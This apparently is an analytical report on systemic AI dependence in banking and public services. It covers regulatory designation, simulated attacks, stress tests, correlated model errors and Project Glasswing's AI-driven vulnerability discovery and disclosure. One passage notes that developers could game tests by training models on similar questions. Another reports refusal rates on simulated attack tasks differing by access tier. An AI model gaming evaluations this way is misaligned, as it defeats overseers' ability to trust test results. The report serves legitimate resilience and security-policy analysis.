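The AI Consortium, a group of firms and officials, is studying concentration among model providers, according to Breeden's letter. Another body has drawn up a standard division of security responsibilities between banks and AI suppliers. Such voluntary work can establish who should do what, but it gives a regulator no power over a developer that declines to cooperate.

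### Models sold through a designated cloud

A bank can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The British regime covers both cloud businesses but not Anthropic. Regulators might therefore oversee the model when a bank uses it through one of those clouds, but not when the bank buys access from Anthropic.

The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* confirms that oversight applies only to systemic services, but does not list them. Basic computing and storage are obvious candidates. Amazon's service for renting access to other companies' AI models might also count if enough banks used it for essential work, but neither the statute nor the Treasury's announcement settles this.

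Even if the service were covered, the duties would fall on Amazon. Supply-chain rules might lead Amazon to ask Anthropic for notice of changes or for details of Anthropic's fallback arrangements, but they would not let a British regulator question Anthropic as a designated supplier. A bank that contracts directly with Anthropic would gain nothing from Amazon's duties.

How much this matters depends on what goes wrong. Oversight of cloud providers would have added little during Anthropic's 2025 faults, which mostly did not affect customers who used Claude through those providers. In June 2026, Amazon could have met every British rule on resilience and still been unable to offer Fable 5.

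Google and Microsoft develop models as well as hosting them. If a bank uses Gemini through Google Cloud, the designated company belongs to the same group as the developer, so its duty of openness may give regulators access to information about the model. But the Treasury designates individual entities, and the team that trains the model may work for a different entity in the group.

### A model provider with 40 banks

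Suppose 40 British banks use an AI developer's model, but only to draft emails and search internal documents. The number of firms using a supplier is one factor in the statutory test for designation. If the model disappeared, thousands of employees would work more slowly, but customers could still make payments. The services would not be material enough, so the Treasury would have no good reason to designate the developer.

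Now suppose 12 of the 40 banks, including several of the largest, also use the model to review payments that simple rules have flagged as possible fraud. Each day the rules flag 100,000 payments across the 12 banks. The model clears 95,000 of them within seconds, and staff examine the other 5,000.

If the model fails, all 100,000 payments a day go to the staff. Even if the banks tripled their capacity by calling in everyone they could, they would check only 15,000 a day, and the backlog would grow by 85,000 a day. After three days, 255,000 payments would be waiting, including wages and house deposits. The banks could instead release the payments unchecked, but that would attract criminals once the news got out. Either choice could damage confidence in the banks, so the case for designation would be strong, even though the other 28 customers add little to it.

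The case weakens again if each of the twelve banks has a tested second model and can switch to it within an hour. If flagged payments arrive at an even rate, about 4,200 would come in during that hour. The delay would be a nuisance but hard to call a threat to financial stability. However, no bank could confirm on its own that the second developer had enough capacity for all twelve at once and did not depend on whatever had just failed. Regulators could check this if they had the authority to ask both developers about their capacity and shared suppliers.

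Regulators would first have to find out which banks depend on the model. Eight of the twelve banks might have bought their fraud checks from a software company that uses the model inside its product. A register that recorded only the seller would list that company eight times and the model's developer four times, even though all twelve banks rely on its model. The registers due from March 2027 will be much more useful for overseeing AI if they name the model behind each important service. Regulators should probably ask for this even when a bank has to get the model's name from its supplier.

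If the Treasury did designate the developer, the developer's fraud-review service would presumably count as systemic, but its public chatbot would not. A less obvious problem would arise if the model kept working but started clearing payments it should have stopped. The statute covers a "failure in" a service as well as disruption to it, which seems broad enough to include wrong answers. To apply this in practice, the developer and the banks would need to agree on how many errors amount to an incident, and someone would have to keep checking a sample of the payments the model had cleared.

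### The case against designation

Bank managers might treat a place on the list as a seal of approval and check the supplier less carefully. The Treasury has tried to prevent this by saying that designation implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of a service. This disclaimer may have little effect on firms that rely heavily on suppliers' assurances. The danger seems greater for AI than for cloud storage because banks understand outside models poorly.

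The regime does help banks, because it requires designated suppliers to share more about their tests and incidents. Supervisors could then ask each bank for evidence that a supplier's certificate cannot provide, such as the date the bank last processed a day's payments without the supplier. If fewer banks could provide such evidence after a designation than before it, the objection would have been right. Oversight began only a few months ago, so it is too early to tell.

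Designation could also help the largest suppliers stay large. A cautious buyer may feel safer choosing a company that the Bank of England watches, and Google said in July that the regime could increase "trust between all parties". But designated companies bear compliance costs that smaller rivals avoid, and their exit plans should make it easier for customers to leave. Three companies already dominate cloud computing so heavily that the effect is unlikely to matter much there. The market for AI models looked more open in 2024, so designating one developer well before its competitors could do more harm. The Treasury could reduce that risk by assessing all developers with similar roles in banking at the same time, as it apparently did with cloud providers.

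The most serious doubt, reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026), is that EU regulators may have limited control over American cloud providers even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. The subsidiary signs the contracts, but engineers at the parent company may run the systems. The outage of October 2025 began in Virginia. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within a year. This gives the authorities a company to deal with, but the subsidiary may not employ the people who can fix a fault.

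Britain has gone further in one respect, since two of its November designations, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., are American entities. It could also designate an American AI developer. Its main leverage would be access to British financial firms. A large developer would be reluctant to lose their business, but the firms might need the developer even more. The government has also sought broader powers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause tabled in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

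None of these powers would override an order from the developer's own government. If Washington withdrew a model again, a designated developer might have to warn the Bank of England promptly and carry out its exit plan. Both would be improvements on what happened in June 2026. But the twelve banks would still lose the model, and how many payments they delayed would depend on whether they had a replacement that the same order could not remove.

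## Simulated attacks and stress tests in finance

A bank can assure its regulator that it has a fallback for every important system even if it has never used any of them. Financial regulators have two ways of checking, and both can expose structural weaknesses. In a threat-led penetration test, hired experts attack a bank's live systems as real attackers would. In a stress test, regulators work out whether banks would survive a severe but plausible event, such as a deep recession.

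### How a simulated attack works

CBEST, Britain's scheme for simulated attacks, began in 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, firms take part at regulators' request, voluntarily, or after an incident.

The regulator first chooses services whose disruption could threaten financial stability, the firm or its customers. The firm proposes which of the systems behind those services to test, and they then agree on what the testers should try to do, such as read confidential data, alter records or stop a service. For example, if a bank screened payments with an AI model, the regulator might choose payments, and the bank should then list the model among the systems behind them.

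Only a small control group of senior staff knows about the test. The EU has a similar rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

An outside intelligence company then spends about ten weeks studying the firm as an attacker would and working out who is likely to target it. It writes fictional scenarios that draw on real attacks and favour probable threats over merely possible ones. A second company uses these scenarios to attack the firm's live systems for about 14 weeks. The control group can halt the attack at any time if it might cause damage. When simulating a destructive attack, the testers may continue until they could do harm, then stop. They may also get some help, such as access to an internal network, because real attackers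 can spend months on a break-in.

After a simulated attack, the testers report how far they got, how well the firm's staff detected them, and what they could have done with more time. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* stresses that there is no pass mark. The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator comments on it. The test usually takes nine to twelve months, and supervisors follow the repairs for another six to twelve months or longer.

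The EU's version follows much the same steps. It applies to the largest banks, the main exchanges and payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, among others. Authorities can exempt a firm if the risk does not justify a test. Each test must include at least three scenarios and at least 12 weeks of active attack. One scenario may involve a threat that nobody has yet seen, so a test could cover new kinds of AI failure. Attackers and defenders then replay the attack together, and the firm's repair plan must identify the root cause of every weakness found. *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, says critical firms should expect a test every three years.

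The EU rules also allow several financial firms that share a technology supplier to run a pooled test. At least one scenario must then cover the supplier's own systems. Pooled testing is probably the best existing template for testing a foundation model that many banks use, since a test of one bank would reveal little about the supplier's other customers.

### What testers find most often

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which contains the most recent published findings, covers 13 CBEST tests in 2025 in which the testers recorded 469 successful tactics. Most of the weaknesses it describes are ordinary. Firms had left systems unpatched or badly configured, and some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Many accounts had more access than they needed. Poorly tuned alarms let testers go unnoticed in the early stages, and networks without internal barriers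 let them move from less important systems to critical ones. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

Firms also scored their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and their average scores exceeded their targets in every area. Some of these scores may have been fair, since a firm can understand its attackers well and still have weak passwords. But a regulator that relied on self-assessment alone would have had a much more favorable view of firms' security than the testers did.

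The previous round had also found continued gaps in basic defences, according to FIN, a financial news site. The findings on excessive access are probably the most relevant to a bank that gives AI agents access to its systems.

### The American bank test of 2009

In early 2009, investors did not know how much American banks would lose on mortgages and other loans, and many doubted that the banks could survive. The Federal Reserve and other regulators responded by testing the 19 largest bank holding companies.

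Supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3% and house prices fell by 22% in 2009, and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. Each bank estimated its losses under both scenarios. Supervisors challenged and adjusted these estimates, then calculated how much capital each bank would have left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

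A hypothetical bank with $50 billion of capital might expect $60 billion of losses, partly offset by $30 billion of income. It would end up with $20 billion of capital. If regulators required $25 billion, it would be $5 billion short.

On 7 May 2009 the regulators published the results for each bank. The 19 banks stood to lose about $600 billion in the harsher scenario, and ten needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Bank of America alone needed $33.9 billion. Those ten had until November to make up the shortfalls. Nine did, and the tenth, the lender GMAC, needed more government money.

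Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than the 8.9% regulators had assumed in the harsher scenario. The test was still useful, since it gave investors comparable figures and set the amount of capital each weak bank had to raise. The Treasury had promised to provide capital if private investors would not. Without that promise, publishing a list of weak banks might have started a panic.

The process of choosing a scenario, estimating the harm and comparing it with the available reserves transfers well to AI, but the use of capital as the reserve does not. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that capital works because it is in the same unit as the loss and because later income can replace lost money. A hospital cannot undo a missed cancer scan with a reserve fund. Its reserves would have to be trained staff, recent copies of records and a second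 system with spare capacity, and a test would have to measure each separately.

### Starting from the failure

An ordinary stress test estimates the damage a given event would do, while a reverse stress test starts from the failure of the institution and works back to the conditions that could cause it. A bank might suppose that it cannot pay depositors on a Monday morning, then ask what would have to happen over the weekend to cause this. It might find that a run on deposits combined with a payment system outage would be enough, though it could survive either one alone.

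Nagaraj and Lee argue that this approach matters most when analysts can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they consider normal for AI agents. That seems right for foundation models too. Few customers would have written a scenario in which an American export order removed a model on a Friday evening. A customer that started by assuming that both the model and the backup were gone would have found the same weakness without predicting the order.

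### Whether testing makes firms stronger

The best evidence that testing improves resilience is the capital banks raised in 2009, but the government had also promised support, so the effect of the test is hard to isolate. Tests can also correct firms' assumptions about their fallbacks. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that, after the Bank of England's test, regulators warned that large payments between institutions may be too complex and specialised to move elsewhere if the infrastructure fails.

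The evidence from CBEST is harder to interpret. Every test leads to repairs that the regulator follows, but testers keep finding the same basic weaknesses. Different firms take part each year, so these repeated findings do not show that firms fail to improve after a test. It would be fairer to test the same firm again a few years later and compare the results. An expert quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to run automated checks as well. This criticism applies even more strongly to AI, because a provider can change its model the week after a test.

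Firms can also learn to pass a test without becoming safer. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that the losses projected for American banks in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. A bank that can predict its result can adjust its business to suit the test, and may take on risks that the test does not measure.

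The rules for simulated attacks include safeguards against cheating. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report. The Bank urges firms to change testers between rounds and questions any that do not. AI developers could also cheat by training a model on questions like those in the test. A test of AI dependence should therefore use cases from the customer's own work that the developer has never seen.

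### What a test of AI dependence would examine

The simplest exercise simulates the loss of a provider. A bank would switch off its access to a model for a few hours and measure how long each important service took to recover. The group running the exercise would be able to restore access. If every bank that used the model did this at the same time, regulators could also see whether the remaining providers had enough capacity. The first trials should probably use copies of live systems, because a fallback that failed on a busy day would hurt customers.

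Corrupted outputs need a different exercise, since the service appears to work normally. Testers could slip cases with known answers into ordinary work, let the model give wrong answers to some of them, and see whether anyone noticed before a decision took effect. As in CBEST, the staff who check the answers shouldn't know the test date. The control group would need a list of the planted cases so that none of them harmed a customer.

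Regulators could test whether many firms would make the same error by sending the same cases through each firm's complete system and counting the cases that every firm got wrong. Testing the models alone would not be enough. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that shared dependencies can make AI systems fail together "even where the underlying AI models differ".

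The group also discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. Some members worried that an emergency switch used to stop a faulty AI system could also stop payments across the financial system. A good test would therefore include using the switch.

Regulators would have to decide how much to publish. Publishing the 2009 stress test results helped because investors could act on each bank's shortfall. For simulated attacks, the Bank publishes only anonymous summaries, since a list of each firm's weaknesses would help attackers. A regulator could probably publish how long a country's payment services would take to recover from losing a major AI provider, but keep the details of each bank's fallback private.

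### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Several experiments have measured how often language models make the same errors. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another set of 14,042. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

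Random guessing is a low baseline, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers, so people's wrong answers would probably also match more than a third of the time. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A bank that picks the two best models as its main system and its backup may therefore get fewer mistakes than it would with weaker models, but a larger share of those mistakes will coincide.

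The same researchers also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of them would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections are reasonable, since some applicants are a poor match for the job. But if banks used similar models to judge loan applications, they might all misjudge the same customer.

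Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a panel of models adds to a single one. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would raise that to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

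Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so a bank should expect lower error rates than these on routine work. The result is also in tension with Zinner's finding that correlation nearly vanished after an adjustment for difficulty. Kohli's own adjustment explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, but it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss what makes a question hard for a model.

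The third experiment suggests that choosing a backup from a different developer helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge true and false claims from five datasets, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. If both models wrongly accept a share *p* of false claims, the share that both accept is:

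*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose that each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate instead lowers it to 4.2%. In this example, making the backup more accurate reduces shared errors more than making it less similar to the main model.

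Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations, within and across model families, by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method of reading the models, such pairing slightly increased shared errors. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims.

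Another check works without knowing the right answers. A tester asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models confidently give the same wrong answer and reject the right one, so models that pass may still share an error.

Whether models fail together also depends on the form of the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models. At least one of them was almost always right on multiple-choice questions, but there were open-ended mathematics and code problems that every model got wrong. The same science questions followed either pattern, depending on whether the models could see a list of possible answers. Correlations between pairs of models also understated how often all of them failed, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.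 Most office work has no list of answers to choose from, so a multiple-choice test would probably make a bank's backups look better than they are.

### A mathematical model of agents that share a fault

Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, explore what such shared errors could do to a financial system. They calculate the expected harm from one AI agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far its effects reach. They then assume that many institutions' agents run on the same foundation model, so separate mistakes average out but a fault in the model does not.

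The paper concludes that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk when the harm is irreversible. That conclusion depends largely on the explicit assumption that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action, an assumption that fits some actions better than others. A bank could, for example, hold every large payment for an hour to give a reviewer time to cancel it. Nagaraj and Lee would probably count the hold as prevention, because the agent could no longer send money immediately.

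Using several different models does not solve everything either. Agents that share no software can still all sell at once if they copy each other more during a crisis. An attacker also gains more from breaking into a model with more users, so a model becomes a better target as its user base grows if the cost of an attack stays the same, as the paper assumes.

### What the Bank of England has begun

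In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden replied in April that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber and operational testing, but did not promise a separate test. A taskforce of firms and authorities had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. These should help banks prepare for more effective attacks, which is a different problem from losing a model that the banks themselves rely on.

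The Bank is also working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets. The worry is herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. If a fall in prices leads a hundred agents to sell, their sales push prices down further and may set off another round of selling. The researchers want to know when this happens and whether giving the agents different goals could prevent it. A simulation can test thousands of market crashes without risk, but its results depend on whether the simulated agents behave like those that firms use.

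### A reverse stress test for a benefits service

Suppose a national benefits service receives 20,000 valid claims each working day. One foundation model reads the documents and drafts decisions, which staff approve. The service defines failure as 50,000 households simultaneously going without money they are owed, and its planners ask what could cause this.

If the model became unavailable, the staff might process 6,000 claims a day by hand, or 10,000 with emergency help from other departments, and the rest would join a queue. Alternatively, an update might make the model reject 5% of valid claims, with busy staff approving those rejections. The service could add a second model to check every rejection. If the second model had the same error rate and the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.3, both would wrongly reject about 335 claims a day, compared with 50 if their errors were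 independent.

| Cause | Households added each working day | Working days until failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model unavailable, usual staff | 14,000 | Fewer than 4 |
| Model unavailable, emergency staff | 10,000 | 5 |
| Model wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims | 1,000 | 50 |
| The same, with a second model checking | 335 | About 150 |

The outage is faster, but everyone would know about it on the first morning. The wrong rejections could go on for ten weeks, and the second model would mostly provide more time. A better safeguard would be for staff to decide 200 valid claims a day without seeing the model's draft. At a 5% error rate, they would find about ten wrong rejections a day, so the fault should become obvious within the first week.

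The planners would also find that one failure can cause the other. If managers discovered the wrong rejections only after ten weeks and then switched the model off, staff would have 50,000 old cases to reopen and 20,000 new ones arriving every day. Even with emergency help, 100,000 households would be waiting a week later.

The service could prevent much of this harm by changing how it pays people. Existing recipients could keep receiving their last approved amount through a system that never calls the model. New claimants could get a provisional payment after five days, which the service would later recover from anyone who didn't qualify. This would cost some money in overpayments and fraud, and ministers would have to agree to it in advance. The service should also check its estimate of 6,000 claims a day, perhaps by having one office work without the model for a day each month, which would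 also keep staff in practice.

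## Project Glasswing and the search for flaws before attackers find them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. The model could find security flaws in software, and write programs that exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release.

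Glasswing searched for flaws in the operating systems, browsers and other components that thousands of firms share, whereas a penetration test probes one firm's defences. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the American bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations received access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). The model's first finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it.

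### How much the search found

After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical severity. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious. Only some of the partners had answered Anthropic's survey, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

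Outsiders can check very little of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they can see only the open-source findings. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the public record doesn't change. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

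The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and partly agreed with him. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

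The advance in finding flaws was harder to measure. Notable organisations published about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). But an older model might also have found many of them if someone had spent $100 million on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was probably better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity more accurately.

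For infrastructure operators, the advance in exploitation may matter more. It shortens the time between someone learning of a flaw and someone using it in an attack, so every delay in repairing software becomes more dangerous.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Security researchers usually handle new flaws through coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maintainer privately and keep the flaw secret for a fixed period while the maintainer prepares a fix.

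In Anthropic's open-source programme, a Claude model first identifies a suspected flaw, called a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report. Anthropic also publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic hasn't altered those details.

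The report goes privately to the maintainer, sometimes with a suggested repair. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. The maintainer then releases the repair, but a hospital's server stays vulnerable until somebody installs it. Publication comes last, and Anthropic currently waits up to 90 days, after which it may publish even if the maintainer has repaired nothing. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore the report indefinitely.

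| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587, counting only those the model had rated serious | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Coopersmith (2026) gives the reporting and repair figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. In November, Anthropic (2026) stated on the dashboard that reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined. This percentage somewhat overstates the model's performance because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will not fix.

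Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without having the outside firms check them, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. In October it introduced a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to check them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the curl project decided 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner were not vulnerabilities.

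Even the number of repairs is disputed. Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, while its public ledger of individual findings listed 202. By November the figures were 629 and 217. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidate flaws. That seems unfair, since reviewers had examined only about a sixth of the candidates. But even by Anthropic's higher count, maintainers had repaired only one in eight of the flaws they knew about.

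### Why repair falls behind

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 149 a week and the number of repaired flaws by about 23, so the backlog grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The true repair rate is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

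Suppose a software project's volunteer team can repair six flaws a week and normally receives five reports. If AI raises the number of reports to 50 a week, the backlog grows by 44 a week and reaches 440 after ten weeks. A flaw reported then will wait about 17 months if the team repairs flaws in the order they were reported. Finding flaws twice as fast would lengthen the queue without speeding up repairs.

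The team could still cope if only five of the 50 were serious and it repaired those first, but it would need reliable severity ratings to identify them. Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Epoch AI may have been right that Mythos judges severity better than earlier models, but a team that trusted its ratings would still treat nearly every finding as urgent.

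Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for flaws the company reports on or after 1 January 2027 to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a possible 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress. The volunteer team could repair about 77 flaws in 90 days but only about 26 in 30. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and the team would badly need such an agreement.

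A decent argument for the shorter limit is that a flaw may not stay secret for the 90 days it sits in a queue. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people were already finding the same ones.

More money and staff for fixing flaws would help more than better ways of finding them. Companies that own their code seem to fix it much faster than volunteers do. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic and OpenAI, launched a shared response team called Akrites in June for critical open-source projects (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). Models can write fixes too, but The Hacker News warns that these can introduce new flaws, so somebody still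 has to test them.

### Who gets the model

Anthropic chose the partners, and in June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible test, close to the legal one for critical infrastructure, but a private company applied it, and its choices had commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products and got the model months before some of their competitors.

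Organisations outside the programme still benefit when a partner repairs shared software. A hospital with no connection to Glasswing is safer once it installs Microsoft's fixes, although it now has more of them to install. It gets no such help with software that only it uses. Large banks write much of their own code, some of it decades old, so exclusion probably harms them more than it harms a small clinic that buys all its software off the shelf.

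In July 2026 the press reported that large British banks had no access to the model. JPMorganChase, which competes with several of them, had been using it since at least April.

Anthropic widened access on 6 October by expanding a programme that lets security teams apply for one of three levels. In a test of 50 simulated attack tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 46 at the lowest level, which is for defensive work. At the next level, for authorised testers, it refused none and completed 34. A British bank on the lowest level could analyse its own flaws but could hardly rehearse a full attack. It is unclear how many of the banks have since gained access, and at which level.

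A regulator could choose the defenders instead. The Bank of England knows which firms matter most to British finance, and nobody would suspect it of favouring Anthropic's customers. However, after the June export order, the US government at first restored access to the newer Mythos 5 only for American organisations. British banks might have waited even longer if Washington had run the whole programme. Governments would need to agree in advance on a share of access for foreign operators, particularly those whose failure would spread across borders.

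The case for a short list also weakens with time, because keeping a water company off it protects nobody once attackers have an equivalent tool. OpenAI adopted a similar approach in September, when it first limited its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But other developers may release comparable models without safeguards, and Anthropic expected in June that many would have such models within six to 12 months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users. More than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*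 (2026).

### A weakness that nobody can patch

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

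These weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so no maintainer can repair them with a few lines of code. The remedy is to replace the algorithms wherever they are used. Post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, already exist and rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Replacement is slow because so many products use the same algorithms. A bank with two AI suppliers on different clouds might find that both protect its data with the same algorithm, which makes that algorithm a possible source of common-cause failure.

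Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch to post-quantum encryption forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's technology chief as saying that there is no immediate threat and that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The remaining 30% probably includes traffic from old equipment that will be the hardest to change.

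The announcement went badly at first. On 30 November Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, without explaining what AI companies had found. But the NSA and two other agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Operators could reasonably have wondered whether the weakness was in the newer standards they were being told to adopt. The NCSC cleared this up on 3 December, but the conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

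Withholding the algorithms' names also leaves a hospital with 300 systems unable to tell which ones to replace first. It can at least make the next replacement easier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to build systems that let them swap one algorithm for another. The same design would help with foundation models. A hospital that sends every request through one replaceable connection can change models much faster than one that has written a supplier's name into forty programs.

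### Who should hold such knowledge

Anthropic appears to have handled the cryptographic findings responsibly. It told the government promptly, and it had published other attacks on cryptography earlier in 2026 only because they affected no system in use. A company that makes a discovery is also the first to know about it and can limit knowledge of it to a few employees within hours. But a company that sells hacking tools to defenders gains from public alarm about hacking, and no law clearly obliges it to be as careful next time. Each developer also sets its own rules. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers the flaws that OpenAI finds, so a volunteer maintainer may have to deal with two companies' procedures at once.

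Giving everything to an intelligence agency would create a different conflict of interest. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks foreign ones, so it can have reasons to leave a flaw unfixed. This time it pushed for replacement. Still, the NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels, and a country without as close a relationship with Washington may have had to wait for the press release.

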